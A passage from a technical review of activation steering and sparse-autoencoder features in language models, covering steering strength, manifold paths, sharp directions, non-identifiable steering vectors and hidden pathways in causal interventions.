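Adding neighbours raised average success in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, which covered four ways of scoring features and three tasks. The median gain was about 1.2 percentage points. The largest was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%, for making Llama's text less toxic. On Gemma 3 12B, success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by about a point or less.

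The neighbours seem to contribute something that extra features in general do not. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the standard selection successfully reduced toxicity in 68.6% of cases. Core features alone achieved 65.6%, core features with random additions 67.0%, and core features with neighbours 70.2%. Selecting ten times as many features by score gave 66.2%.

It is less clear whether the neighbours help because they share a concept. In Liu and colleagues' examples, a feature for strong anger had related neighbours for profanity and negative emotions, with cosines of about 0.2. But some of the closest neighbours had labels that seem unrelated, such as a feature for differing perspectives in relationships that had a cosine of 0.44 with one for technical errors in programming. The labels may be poor, or the neighbours may help for another reason.

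Adding a core feature's neighbours may help by making the edit stronger. A neighbour with coefficient 0.4 and cosine similarity 0.4 to the core feature adds 0.16 along that feature's direction, and several neighbours together can add substantially more. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) likewise argues that a feature with many close neighbours needs a smaller coefficient to change behaviour. If this explains the gains, raising the core features' own coefficients should produce similar gains, and the neighbours' labels would explain little about why the edit works.

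### When the text itself combines concepts

Researchers can also study how features change when the model itself combines concepts. If an SAE's features behaved like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this by adding up to five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns or noun phrases. They compared the features active on the noun before and after adding adjectives, and called a feature lost if it was active only before.

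Typically, 20% to 60% of the features were lost, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. In a top-k SAE, some losses are unavoidable because a new feature can become active only by displacing another. But losses were also common in SAEs without a fixed number of active features, including those for Gemma 3. Losing a barely active feature counts as much toward the loss rate as losing a strong one.

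In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Bolik and colleagues found that around 80% of the encoder's readings for these features on the noun were close to zero, and few were strongly negative. Most of these features had therefore faded from the noun's activation, and there was little sign that the adjective had pushed them far below zero.

The encoder does not always cause such losses. In toy models whose activations were sums of known, nearly perpendicular directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly activated the union of the features they had used for each direction separately. This suggests that the activation for "yellow shovel" may not be a simple sum, although the toy models had less overlap than a trained dictionary. Bolik and colleagues consider interference between directions too weak to explain the losses on its own. They also doubt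 that specific features simply take over from general ones, because SAEs designed to reduce that problem had similar losses.

These results matter for edits that combine concepts. If a researcher raises the features for "yellow" on the word "shovel", the existing shovel features all keep contributing, whereas some would have switched off if the model had read "yellow shovel". The edit may therefore produce a different activation from the one the model forms when it reads the phrase, even if the features are labeled correctly. Using the difference between the codes for "shovel" and "yellow shovel" would capture the lost features but lengthen the description. If 100 features are active on the noun, a loss of 20% adds 20 lowered features to the list, although the phrases differ by only one word.

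## What heavy steering does to activations and output

As with "yellow" and "shovel", an edit can raise the right features and still produce an activation that the model would not form from text. This risk should grow with the size of the edit, but size can mean the number of features changed, the length of the added vector, or the distance between the edited activation and those the model normally produces. Most studies of strong steering vary the length of the vector, so they can't show whether changing many features is harmful in itself.

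### Feature count, length and distance

Suppose an edit raises k features by a each, and the average cosine between their directions is c̄. The squared length of the added vector is

‖v‖² = a²(k + k(k − 1)c̄)

An activation with 40 nearly perpendicular features, each with coefficient 1, has a length of about 6.3. Raising one feature by 0.2 adds a vector only 3% as long. The table shows the effect of raising 500 features by 0.2 each.

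| Average cosine | Length of added vector | Length relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 22.8 | 3.6 |

No single coefficient is large, but the directions are slightly aligned, so the added vector is several times longer than the activation. Layers in most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before computing from it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and 3.6 times as long, rescaling shrinks the original activation's contribution to 27% of what it was. The model may then lose much of what it had computed from the prompt.

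A vector of the same length can also come from a single feature with a coefficient of 22.8, so length is a poor guide to the number of features. Length also doesn't determine how far the steered activation is from ordinary ones. The difference between two ordinary activations can be a long vector, but adding it to the first gives the second, which is ordinary. A much shorter vector can produce an unusual activation if it points in a direction in which activations hardly vary.

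Increasing a steering vector's coefficient scales every entry in its feature list but leaves the set of features unchanged. Experiments that increase the coefficient on a fixed vector therefore vary the strength of the intervention but not the number of features it changes.

### How effects change with the coefficient

The broadest of these experiments covers 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built a contrastive vector for each behaviour and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Expression of the trait typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of traits, mostly formatting and style,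 benefited from stronger steering.

Steered outputs averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when the researchers prompted models to show the trait instead. If the steering averages include trials with very high coefficients, they understate how well steering works with a well-chosen coefficient. The coefficients are also hard to compare between behaviours, because the same coefficient adds more to the activation when the steering vector is longer.

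The same problem affects their finding that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients, which they illustrate with a vegan persona. Suppose every pair of examples shares a difference of length 1, and each pair adds independent noise of length 5. The average over 10 pairs then has a length of about 1.87, and the average over 100 pairs about 1.12. At the same coefficient, the second vector makes a 40% smaller edit. It also has less noise and probably involves more features, because more pairs contributed to it, so the effect of sample size can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

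Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose a formula for the rise and fall. For each question they take two matched answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours, and utility measures how likely it is to write either. As the steering coefficient m varied at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 14 of Qwen 2.5 7B, preference changed almost linearly near m = 0, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined in both directions before levelling off.

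Their explanation is that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, called the activation manifold, and that later layers process activations less reliably the further they are from it. They represent this loss of reliability by a validity factor between 0 and 1:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the coefficient at which the steered activation meets the surface again, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and p sets how fast it drops. Positive and negative coefficients have their own values of all three. The model for the two measurements is then

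preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and β, β′, b and b′ are constants. The table shows an example with m₀ = 0, β = 0, L = 25 and p = 1.

| Coefficient m | Validity D(m) | Gain in preference, as a multiple of α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 |

The gain peaks at m = 5, where validity has fallen by half. For large m, the gain is roughly proportional to m^(1 − 2p), so it falls towards zero if p is above 1/2 and levels off if p equals 1/2. The formula can therefore describe both the rise and fall in trait expression that Bas and Novak found and the plateau that Xu and colleagues found.

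For steering vectors, the fitted curves had R² values of 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility. These fits are good evidence about the shape of the curves but weaker evidence about its cause. The preference formula has up to nine adjustable parameters. Xu and colleagues also infer validity from the same curves validity is supposed to explain, without measuring how far the activations are from ordinary ones. They use separate validity curves for preference and utility, although a single curve should fit both if one loss of reliability caused both declines. Utility can also fall when the model switches to a sensible third answer, because the measure counts only the two given answers.

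In this account, the number of features has no direct effect. It could matter indirectly, because adding features to an edit may change the edit's angle to the surface, and L is larger for vectors that run along the surface than for vectors that cut across it.

### Measuring the displacement

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured how far steering moved the activations. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. A steering coefficient of 1 moved an activation along the steering direction by the distance between the average good and bad responses.

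One comparison covers three steering methods that use the same direction. Uniform steering adds the vector at every token. The other two change activations only where they fall on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary. One moves the activation to a fixed target position along the direction, and the other reflects it across the boundary.

At layer 32 of 64 in Qwen, uniform steering moved activations further as the coefficient rose from 1 to 5. At 5, their distance along the steering direction was about 50 standard deviations from the average honest response and about 100 from the average compassionate one. Under the selective methods, this distance stayed near zero for compassion and rose only to about 15 for honesty. Herbster and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, which is higher when the steered text is less probable under the unsteered model with a good system prompt. Under uniform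 steering, cross-entropy rose and coherence collapsed at high coefficients.

The table gives each method's scores on Qwen, from 0 to 100, at the best setting that kept coherence at 90% of normal or higher.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 94 | 95 | 83 | 95 |
| Bad system prompt | 31 | 94 | 20 | 91 |
| Uniform steering | 80 | 93 | 71 | 95 |
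| Steering to a target | 66 | 92 | 77 | 95 |
| Reflection | 54 | 93 | 78 | 95 |

Uniform steering with a coefficient of 5 gave the best honesty score and a coherence of 93, even though it moved activations by about 50 standard deviations. A large displacement along one direction therefore doesn't always damage the text. The figure of 50 also overstates how unusual the activations were, because these standard deviations describe averages over whole responses, which vary less than individual tokens do. The selective methods kept activations much closer to the ordinary range, but their cross-entropy remained well above that of normal responses.

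A steered model can also lose ability while still writing coherent text. Llama normally answered 82.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Uniform steering at its best settings lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points for honesty and 7 for compassion. With stronger compassion steering, accuracy fell below 25%, the level of random guessing. Reflection kept accuracy at 78.9% for honesty and 82.1% for compassion. Steering to a target reduced it to 65.8% for honesty, because many activations on neutral questions fell on the wrong side of the boundary and the method changed them too.

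All three methods add multiples of the same direction, so their feature lists differ only in scale. The differences in damage must therefore come from how strongly each method steers and at which tokens. Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet had already found such side effects, with some features changing answers outside the domain their labels suggested.

### Scoring the concept and the text together

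If researchers score answers only on the target concept, they may prefer a steering vector that makes the model repeat one idea incoherently. AxBench, a steering benchmark, therefore uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. It combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 overall, although its arithmetic mean is 1.33.

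Xu and colleagues used AxBench to compare several steering vectors on Gemma 2 9B. Two vectors trained with different objectives had the same concept score, 1.70, but combined scores of 1.45 and 1.56. The ordinary contrastive vector had a concept score of 1.16 and a combined score of 1.06. A vector trained both to increase preference and to preserve utility did best, with scores of 1.85 and 1.65. A higher combined score indicates a more useful edit, but a low one could mean that the edit is too large, points in a harmful direction, or fails to express the concept.

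### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

Ordinary steering moves an activation along a straight line, even if the model's own activations lie along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop with the days in order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

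For each pair of days, they then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the straight line or the curve between the two averages. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

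To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted another curve to the model's unedited answer probabilities and added up how far the steered probabilities were from it. Lower totals mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

A simplified loop shows why a stronger edit can be more natural than a weaker one. The seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and steering moves in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday.

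| Share of the Monday-to-Thursday vector | Length of edit | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3.90 | 1.93 |

Half of the edit puts the activation well inside the circle, and the full edit returns it to the circle. A larger edit moves it off again. In Xu and colleagues' formula, m₀ allows for this kind of return to the surface.

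The curve also makes an edit harder to describe as a list of feature changes. If a dictionary had one feature for each day, the straight edit from Monday to Thursday would lower "Monday" and raise "Thursday" in proportion to the coefficient. The curved path would also raise "Tuesday" and lower it again, then do the same with "Wednesday". The feature changes halfway along the curve are therefore not half of those for the full edit, and a single steering vector cannot describe the whole path.

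Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the output probabilities follow their natural curve, without constraining the search to the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. This supports the claim that the curve matters for the later layers, though the support is weaker for some concepts, such as ages.

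The main comparison covers only points between two ordinary averages, because both paths end at the same place. It doesn't test steering with a very large coefficient, which overshoots the target average. The method also needs labelled examples and a known order, which weekdays have but behaviours such as honesty may not.

A follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for labelled examples by learning the geometry from the model's output probabilities. It reports more natural paths than both the straight line and the fitted curve on weekdays and months, but less natural ones on letters and ages. Part of the difference may come from how the methods edit the model, since the learned method replaces all 4,096 coordinates of the activation while the other two replace only a 64-dimensional part. The weekday result also comes from only 49 distinct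 facts, each worded 21 ways. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a learned approximation to a smooth surface of activations is useful for steering, not that such a surface exists.

### Directions in which small changes matter

Edits of the same length can have very different effects depending on their direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this using the negative log probability of a token that would begin the desired answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, as the loss. They estimated the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. The eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the sharp directions, along which the loss curves most.

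Moving a distance t along an eigenvector changes the loss by approximately

gt + ½λt²

where g is the initial slope and λ is the eigenvalue. If g = −1, a small step in the positive direction helps. With λ = 0.04, the step continues to reduce the loss relative to its starting value until t = 50, but with λ = 4 it does so only until t = 0.5. A sharp direction can therefore become harmful at a strength that would be safe in a flatter direction. The formula holds only near the starting point, so it can't predict the effects of very large edits.

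Azizi and colleagues tested sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal at three layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 36 conditions. They steered with the part of each contrastive vector that lay in the 15 sharpest directions, using ten coefficients from 0.25 to 5. They report that this reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

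These percentages probably overstate how often steering caused a reversal. The paper defines a reversal as any input on which the target token is less probable than an opposing token after steering, even if it was already less probable before steering. Random directions scored between 60% and 86% in most conditions, so a rate of 53% or 70% is little evidence that sharp directions are worse than random ones. The rate of 100% for refusal at every tested layer of Llama 3.1 8B is more striking.

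Removing the sharp directions from the full vector provides better evidence. They made up only 1–5% of its squared length, and the vector without them had a cosine above 0.974 with the original. Yet the vector without them did better in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote full answers. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. Steering towards refusal with the original vector lowered this to 36–44%, while steering with the sharp directions removed raised it to 88–98%.

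These results suggest that even if a feature list reproduced a steering vector with a cosine of 0.974, which would normally count as very accurate, the small missing part could change the effect from more refusals to fewer. Azizi and colleagues did not decompose their vectors into features, so their results don't show whether the sharp part involves few features or many. The 15 sharpest directions were about as unrelated to the 15 directions in which activations vary most as two random sets would be.

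### Comparisons at equal output shift

Two vectors may have different effects at the same coefficient because one changes the model more. One remedy is to adjust the coefficients until both vectors change the output probabilities by the same amount. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) did this in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* with eight models and several kinds of sparse dictionary. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

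Kaneko and colleagues passed their edits through the sparse code at every layer, so the decoder's errors changed the output even without steering. They therefore measured the benefit of steering against each method's own output at a steering coefficient of zero, and reported the effect of the decoder's errors separately. Otherwise, a method with poor reconstructions could appear to steer strongly.

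The paper's own method trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. It was tested on shifting sentiment and choosing true answers, and at equal KL divergence it produced the largest improvement in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 Small, for example, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.167, compared with 0.124 for an ordinary SAE. The methods ranked in the same order at a smaller and a larger KL divergence, so the advantage doesn't come merely from changing the output more.

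Two edits that shift the output equally can still differ in length. For small edits, KL divergence is approximately proportional to the squared length of the edit times the model's sensitivity in that direction. If the model is 100 times as sensitive in one direction as in another, an edit in the first direction needs a tenth of the length to produce the same KL divergence. Azizi and colleagues found ratios of 50 to 3,727 between the largest and smallest curvatures they estimated. If sensitivity varies by similar ratios, two edits with equal KL divergence could differ in length by a factor of 7 to 61.

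Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their matching does not equalise the geometry of the edits or how specific their effects are. It also does not constrain how many features change. Their steering vectors include every feature whose average coefficient differs between positive and negative examples, and the dictionary for GPT-2 Small has 12,288 features per layer.

### Whether feature labels still apply

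Feature labels come from ordinary text, in which each coefficient stays within a certain range. If an edit raises a coefficient far beyond that range, the label may no longer describe the edit's effect. One test is to pass the steered activation back through the SAE and check whether the code has changed by the intended Δz. Xu, Herbster, Bas and Novak steered without SAEs, so they did not run this test, but some of its likely results follow from how encoders work.

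In the earlier two-dimensional example, an encoder with a threshold of 0.6 returned only "Paris" for an edit that raised "Paris" by 1. If the activation starts at zero, raising "Paris" by 10 gives readings of 5 for "capital city", 10 for "Paris" and 5 for "France". All three readings pass the threshold, so the encoder returns three features although the edit raised only one. Stronger steering can therefore add unintended features to the code even when the direction of the edit stays the same.

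Dense edits also run into the limit on active features. Even if every active feature belonged to the edit, the code from one of Yap's SAEs would include less than a third of the features on Yap's shortest list. The code also cannot represent features that the edit lowers below zero. A failed test may therefore reflect the encoder's limits rather than a change in how the model uses the features.

At very large coefficients, the steering vector outweighs the original activation and the encoder's bias, so a top-k encoder selects nearly the same features for every prompt. Researchers could test for this by steering many different texts and measuring how much their codes differ. If the codes hardly differ, they reflect the steering vector and contain little information about the texts.

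Passing the test would not show that a label still applies. The encoder's weights roughly match the dictionary, so adding a feature's direction almost always raises the encoder's reading for that feature. Checking whether the edit changes later layers as the feature does in ordinary text would be more informative. The method of Kaneko and colleagues could help, since it links features in neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations at layer 14 had a clear counterpart at each layer up to 17. Researchers could raise the first feature by increasing amounts and find the strength at which the later ones stop responding as they do in ordinary text. Checking only the output would miss this, because an edit can produce the right behaviour through internal changes that differ from those in ordinary text.

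### Separating density from strength

The dose-response experiments keep the set of features fixed, so they show that strength alone can cause damage, but not that density alone can. The table compares what the main studies control.

| Study | Number of features | Length of the edit | Distance from ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | Fixed for each vector | Varies with the coefficient | Not measured |
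| Xu and colleagues | Fixed for each vector | Varies with the coefficient | Inferred from the fitted curves |
| Herbster and colleagues | Fixed for each vector | Measured | Measured along one direction |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Not measured | Varies along the path | Judged from the output |
| Azizi and colleagues | Not measured | Almost unchanged by removing the sharp part | Not measured |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Not controlled | Not matched | Not matched |

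Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran the experiment that comes closest to testing density separately. They compared raising three features with raising just one of them, by enough that the two edits had about the same length. The joint edit had the larger effect, but three features are far from a dense edit, and the two edit vectors also pointed in different directions.

A fuller experiment would vary the number of features and the length of their sum independently. Researchers could steer with random sets of 1, 10, 100 and 500 features, scale each sum to several fixed lengths, and measure coherence and the target behaviour for every combination. They would need many sets of each size to average out differences between directions. If coherence depended only on length, the number of features would not be the cause of the damage. If larger sets did worse at the same length, the next step would be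 to check whether they also moved activations further from ordinary ones.

Even this design changes the size of each coefficient along with the number of features. At a fixed length of 3.2, about half that of the ordinary activation described earlier, a single feature gets a coefficient of 3.2, while each of 500 nearly perpendicular features gets 0.14. A difference between the effects of the two edits could therefore come from the number of features or the size of each coefficient.

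An edit can add more features while keeping every coefficient at 1 and its length fixed only if the feature directions partly cancel. For the sum of 500 features to be as short as the sum of 40 perpendicular ones, the average cosine between the 500 has to be about −0.0018. Some changes to the coefficients would then barely change the vector, because the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of the features' dot products would be at most 0.08, compared with about 0.29 for the random directions considered earlier. This edit would be a cleaner test of density, but its feature list would be harder to recover from the vector.

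## What a successful intervention shows about the features named in it

A steering experiment usually ends with a check on the model's behaviour. If a vector's feature list includes an increase in politeness and the steered model becomes more polite, this does not confirm the list. The behaviour depends only on the vector, so every other list that adds up to the same vector passes the same check. Quite different vectors, with their own feature lists, may pass it too.

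### Directions that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the point about different vectors with a short argument. For a small edit, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If some direction n has Jn = 0, then

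J(v + n) = Jv

and v + n changes the scores exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of n. The null space of the dictionary gives several lists for one vector, whereas here the vectors themselves differ, and their lists differ by a list for n. If later layers ignored the direction of a wedding feature, for example, a researcher could add any amount of "wedding" to a politeness vector without affecting the output.

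To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath built contrastive vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and added them at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They then added a random direction perpendicular to the trait's vector and used text classifiers to compare the model's outputs with and without this addition on 100 new prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random directions per trait, the mean d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

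They also compared each contrastive vector with the first principal component of the activations, which is the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25.

Some results were less uniform. With 50 random directions per trait, the average d was above 0.2 in three of ten cases. In a test across different kinds of prompts, the average reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisier classifier scores, but noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which should make d smaller.

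### Ignored or only weakly felt

The argument relies on directions that J ignores, but Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't compute J. They collected activations on 200 prompts, found that these varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and treated the rest as ignored. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as ignored whatever the later layers did. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction that text never activates. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those J ignores.

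The only solution to Jn = 0 may be n = 0. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more, and only d columns. A matrix with that many more rows than columns can easily have full column rank, which rules out any other solution.

Direct measurements suggest instead that the model is strongly insensitive to most directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the exact Jacobian of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A layer's largest stretching factor was typically between about a hundred and a million times its smallest. Because these ratios are finite, no layer erases a direction completely, and neither does the product of all the layers' Jacobians. But the product stretches some directions far more than others. Its effective rank, which would be ten if ten directions were equally strong and all others had no effect,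 was only 6.7 out of 4,096 from the first layer to the last.

One direction is a near-exception to full rank, because Llama rescales its final activation to a standard length before computing the scores. An edit that only lengthens that activation therefore has almost no effect on the scores. But the earlier-layer direction that produces this lengthening depends on the prompt. A steering vector stays the same across prompts, so the argument works only if J maps the same direction to roughly zero on every prompt.

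Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, combine prompts in this way by averaging JᵀJ over them and taking the effective rank. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions. This figure can be much higher than for a single prompt, partly because a direction counts even if it matters on only some prompts. The estimate is very uncertain. Sarkar and Deka extrapolated it from the number of influential features in SAEs of increasing size, and its 95% interval, 0 to 4,225, is wider than the range of possible values.

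The argument is therefore more convincing if many directions have almost no effect on later layers. If n is a short vector in one of these directions, v and v + n have nearly the same effect, but a large enough multiple of n will change the output. For example, a researcher could add a small amount of the "wedding" vector to the politeness vector without noticeably changing the output, but not a large amount.

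### Similar scores are not equal effects

Even a real insensitivity to random additions would not rule out that a trait depends on only one direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about 0.016 along any given direction, so random perpendicular additions would leave such a trait almost unchanged, and d would be close to zero. Different steering vectors could produce the trait, but they would all have the same component along that direction, and a feature-level description of this component could still be correct.

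The measured values of d are also close to what chance would give. If the 100 scores in each condition were independent, two identical conditions would differ by about 0.11 on average. The experiment therefore found little sign of a difference in most traits, but it didn't show that the effects are equal.

The output scores changed much more than the trait scores did. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular addition as long as v and measured how far it moved the scores for the next token:

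| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: addition | Llama: steering | Llama: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, the direction that J supposedly ignores changed the scores about as much as steering did. Part of this change could be an equal shift in every token's score, which would leave the probabilities unchanged, but J does not ignore the direction in the sense the argument requires.

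The paper instead emphasises a ratio. Adding the perpendicular vector n to v changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v is a larger edit, because the random vector is almost perpendicular to v and so is √2 times as far from v as v + n is. If the model were equally sensitive to all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and for Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73.

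It is also unclear how much the original vectors changed the traits. Two vectors that do nothing will get the same trait scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but the effect sizes they report compare two steered conditions with each other rather than comparing either one with an unsteered baseline.

The test with principal components makes this gap more serious. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −w is as valid as w. For small edits, reversing a vector reverses its effect. The contrastive vector's effect can therefore match those of both w and −w only if all three have little effect on the trait. Otherwise, a match depends on which sign the software happens to return. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19, a simple explanation is that neither vector changed the classifier's scores much.

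The refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because they pointed in quite different directions but acted through largely the same connections. So successful steering does not identify a unique vector, although the claim that infinitely many vectors are exactly equivalent remains unproven.

### Success through a pathway the model never uses

A successful edit may also work through a different mechanism than its description suggests. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study interventions that move activations outside the range the model produces on its own. They call this divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

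One of their examples is small enough to work through. An activation has four entries, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2: h₂ − 0.5

unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The steering vector is the average of the A activations minus the average of the B activations, which gives v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

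| Activation | Entries | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

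Steering changes the predicted class of both B activations. It changes the first entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations, and the second through unit 1, which the network also uses for the first A activation. A researcher who sees only the predicted class would count both changes as support for the description "raise entries 1 and 2 and lower entry 4".

If we move the first steered activation to the nearest point between the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the total falls back to zero. This point is also the average of the A activations, so the network does not assign even the average A activation to class A. Contrastive vectors are designed to move activations toward such averages, which can be a poor target when a class contains different kinds of examples.

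Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation in the same network leaves all three sums unchanged, since 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 × 3 and 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. This edit is seven times as long as v and moves the activation far outside the natural range, yet it has no effect. The size of a divergence therefore does not show whether it is harmful.

Hidden pathways may affect behaviour only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can produce a third class, C. On natural activations, the signal must exceed 1.25 to do this. When the first B activation is steered, the output of unit 3 lowers the threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tested only with signals below 0.75 would see the intended class every time.

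Divergence seems to be common. Grant and colleagues found it in language models for mean-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and a method that searches for directions to edit. They note that this does not make these experiments' conclusions wrong, because whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if someone only wants to control the output, but it is a problem for the claim that the model ordinarily uses the named features in this way.

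### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already debated this problem for activation patching, in which they replace part of an activation with its value on another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

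Patching h₃ from another input x′ makes the network output x′. So does patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃. That patch gives

h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The variation in the first value has switched on the second, and the patch succeeds through a value that is normally zero.

They then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They searched for a direction in the hidden activations of an MLP, a sub-layer that works on each token separately. These activations have 3,072 entries but the next matrix has only 768 outputs, so here the matrix does have an exact null space, of at least 2,304 dimensions. Patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction in the null space, the reduction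 was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation didn't reduce the preference at all. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with a reduction of 140.7% before removal and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed.

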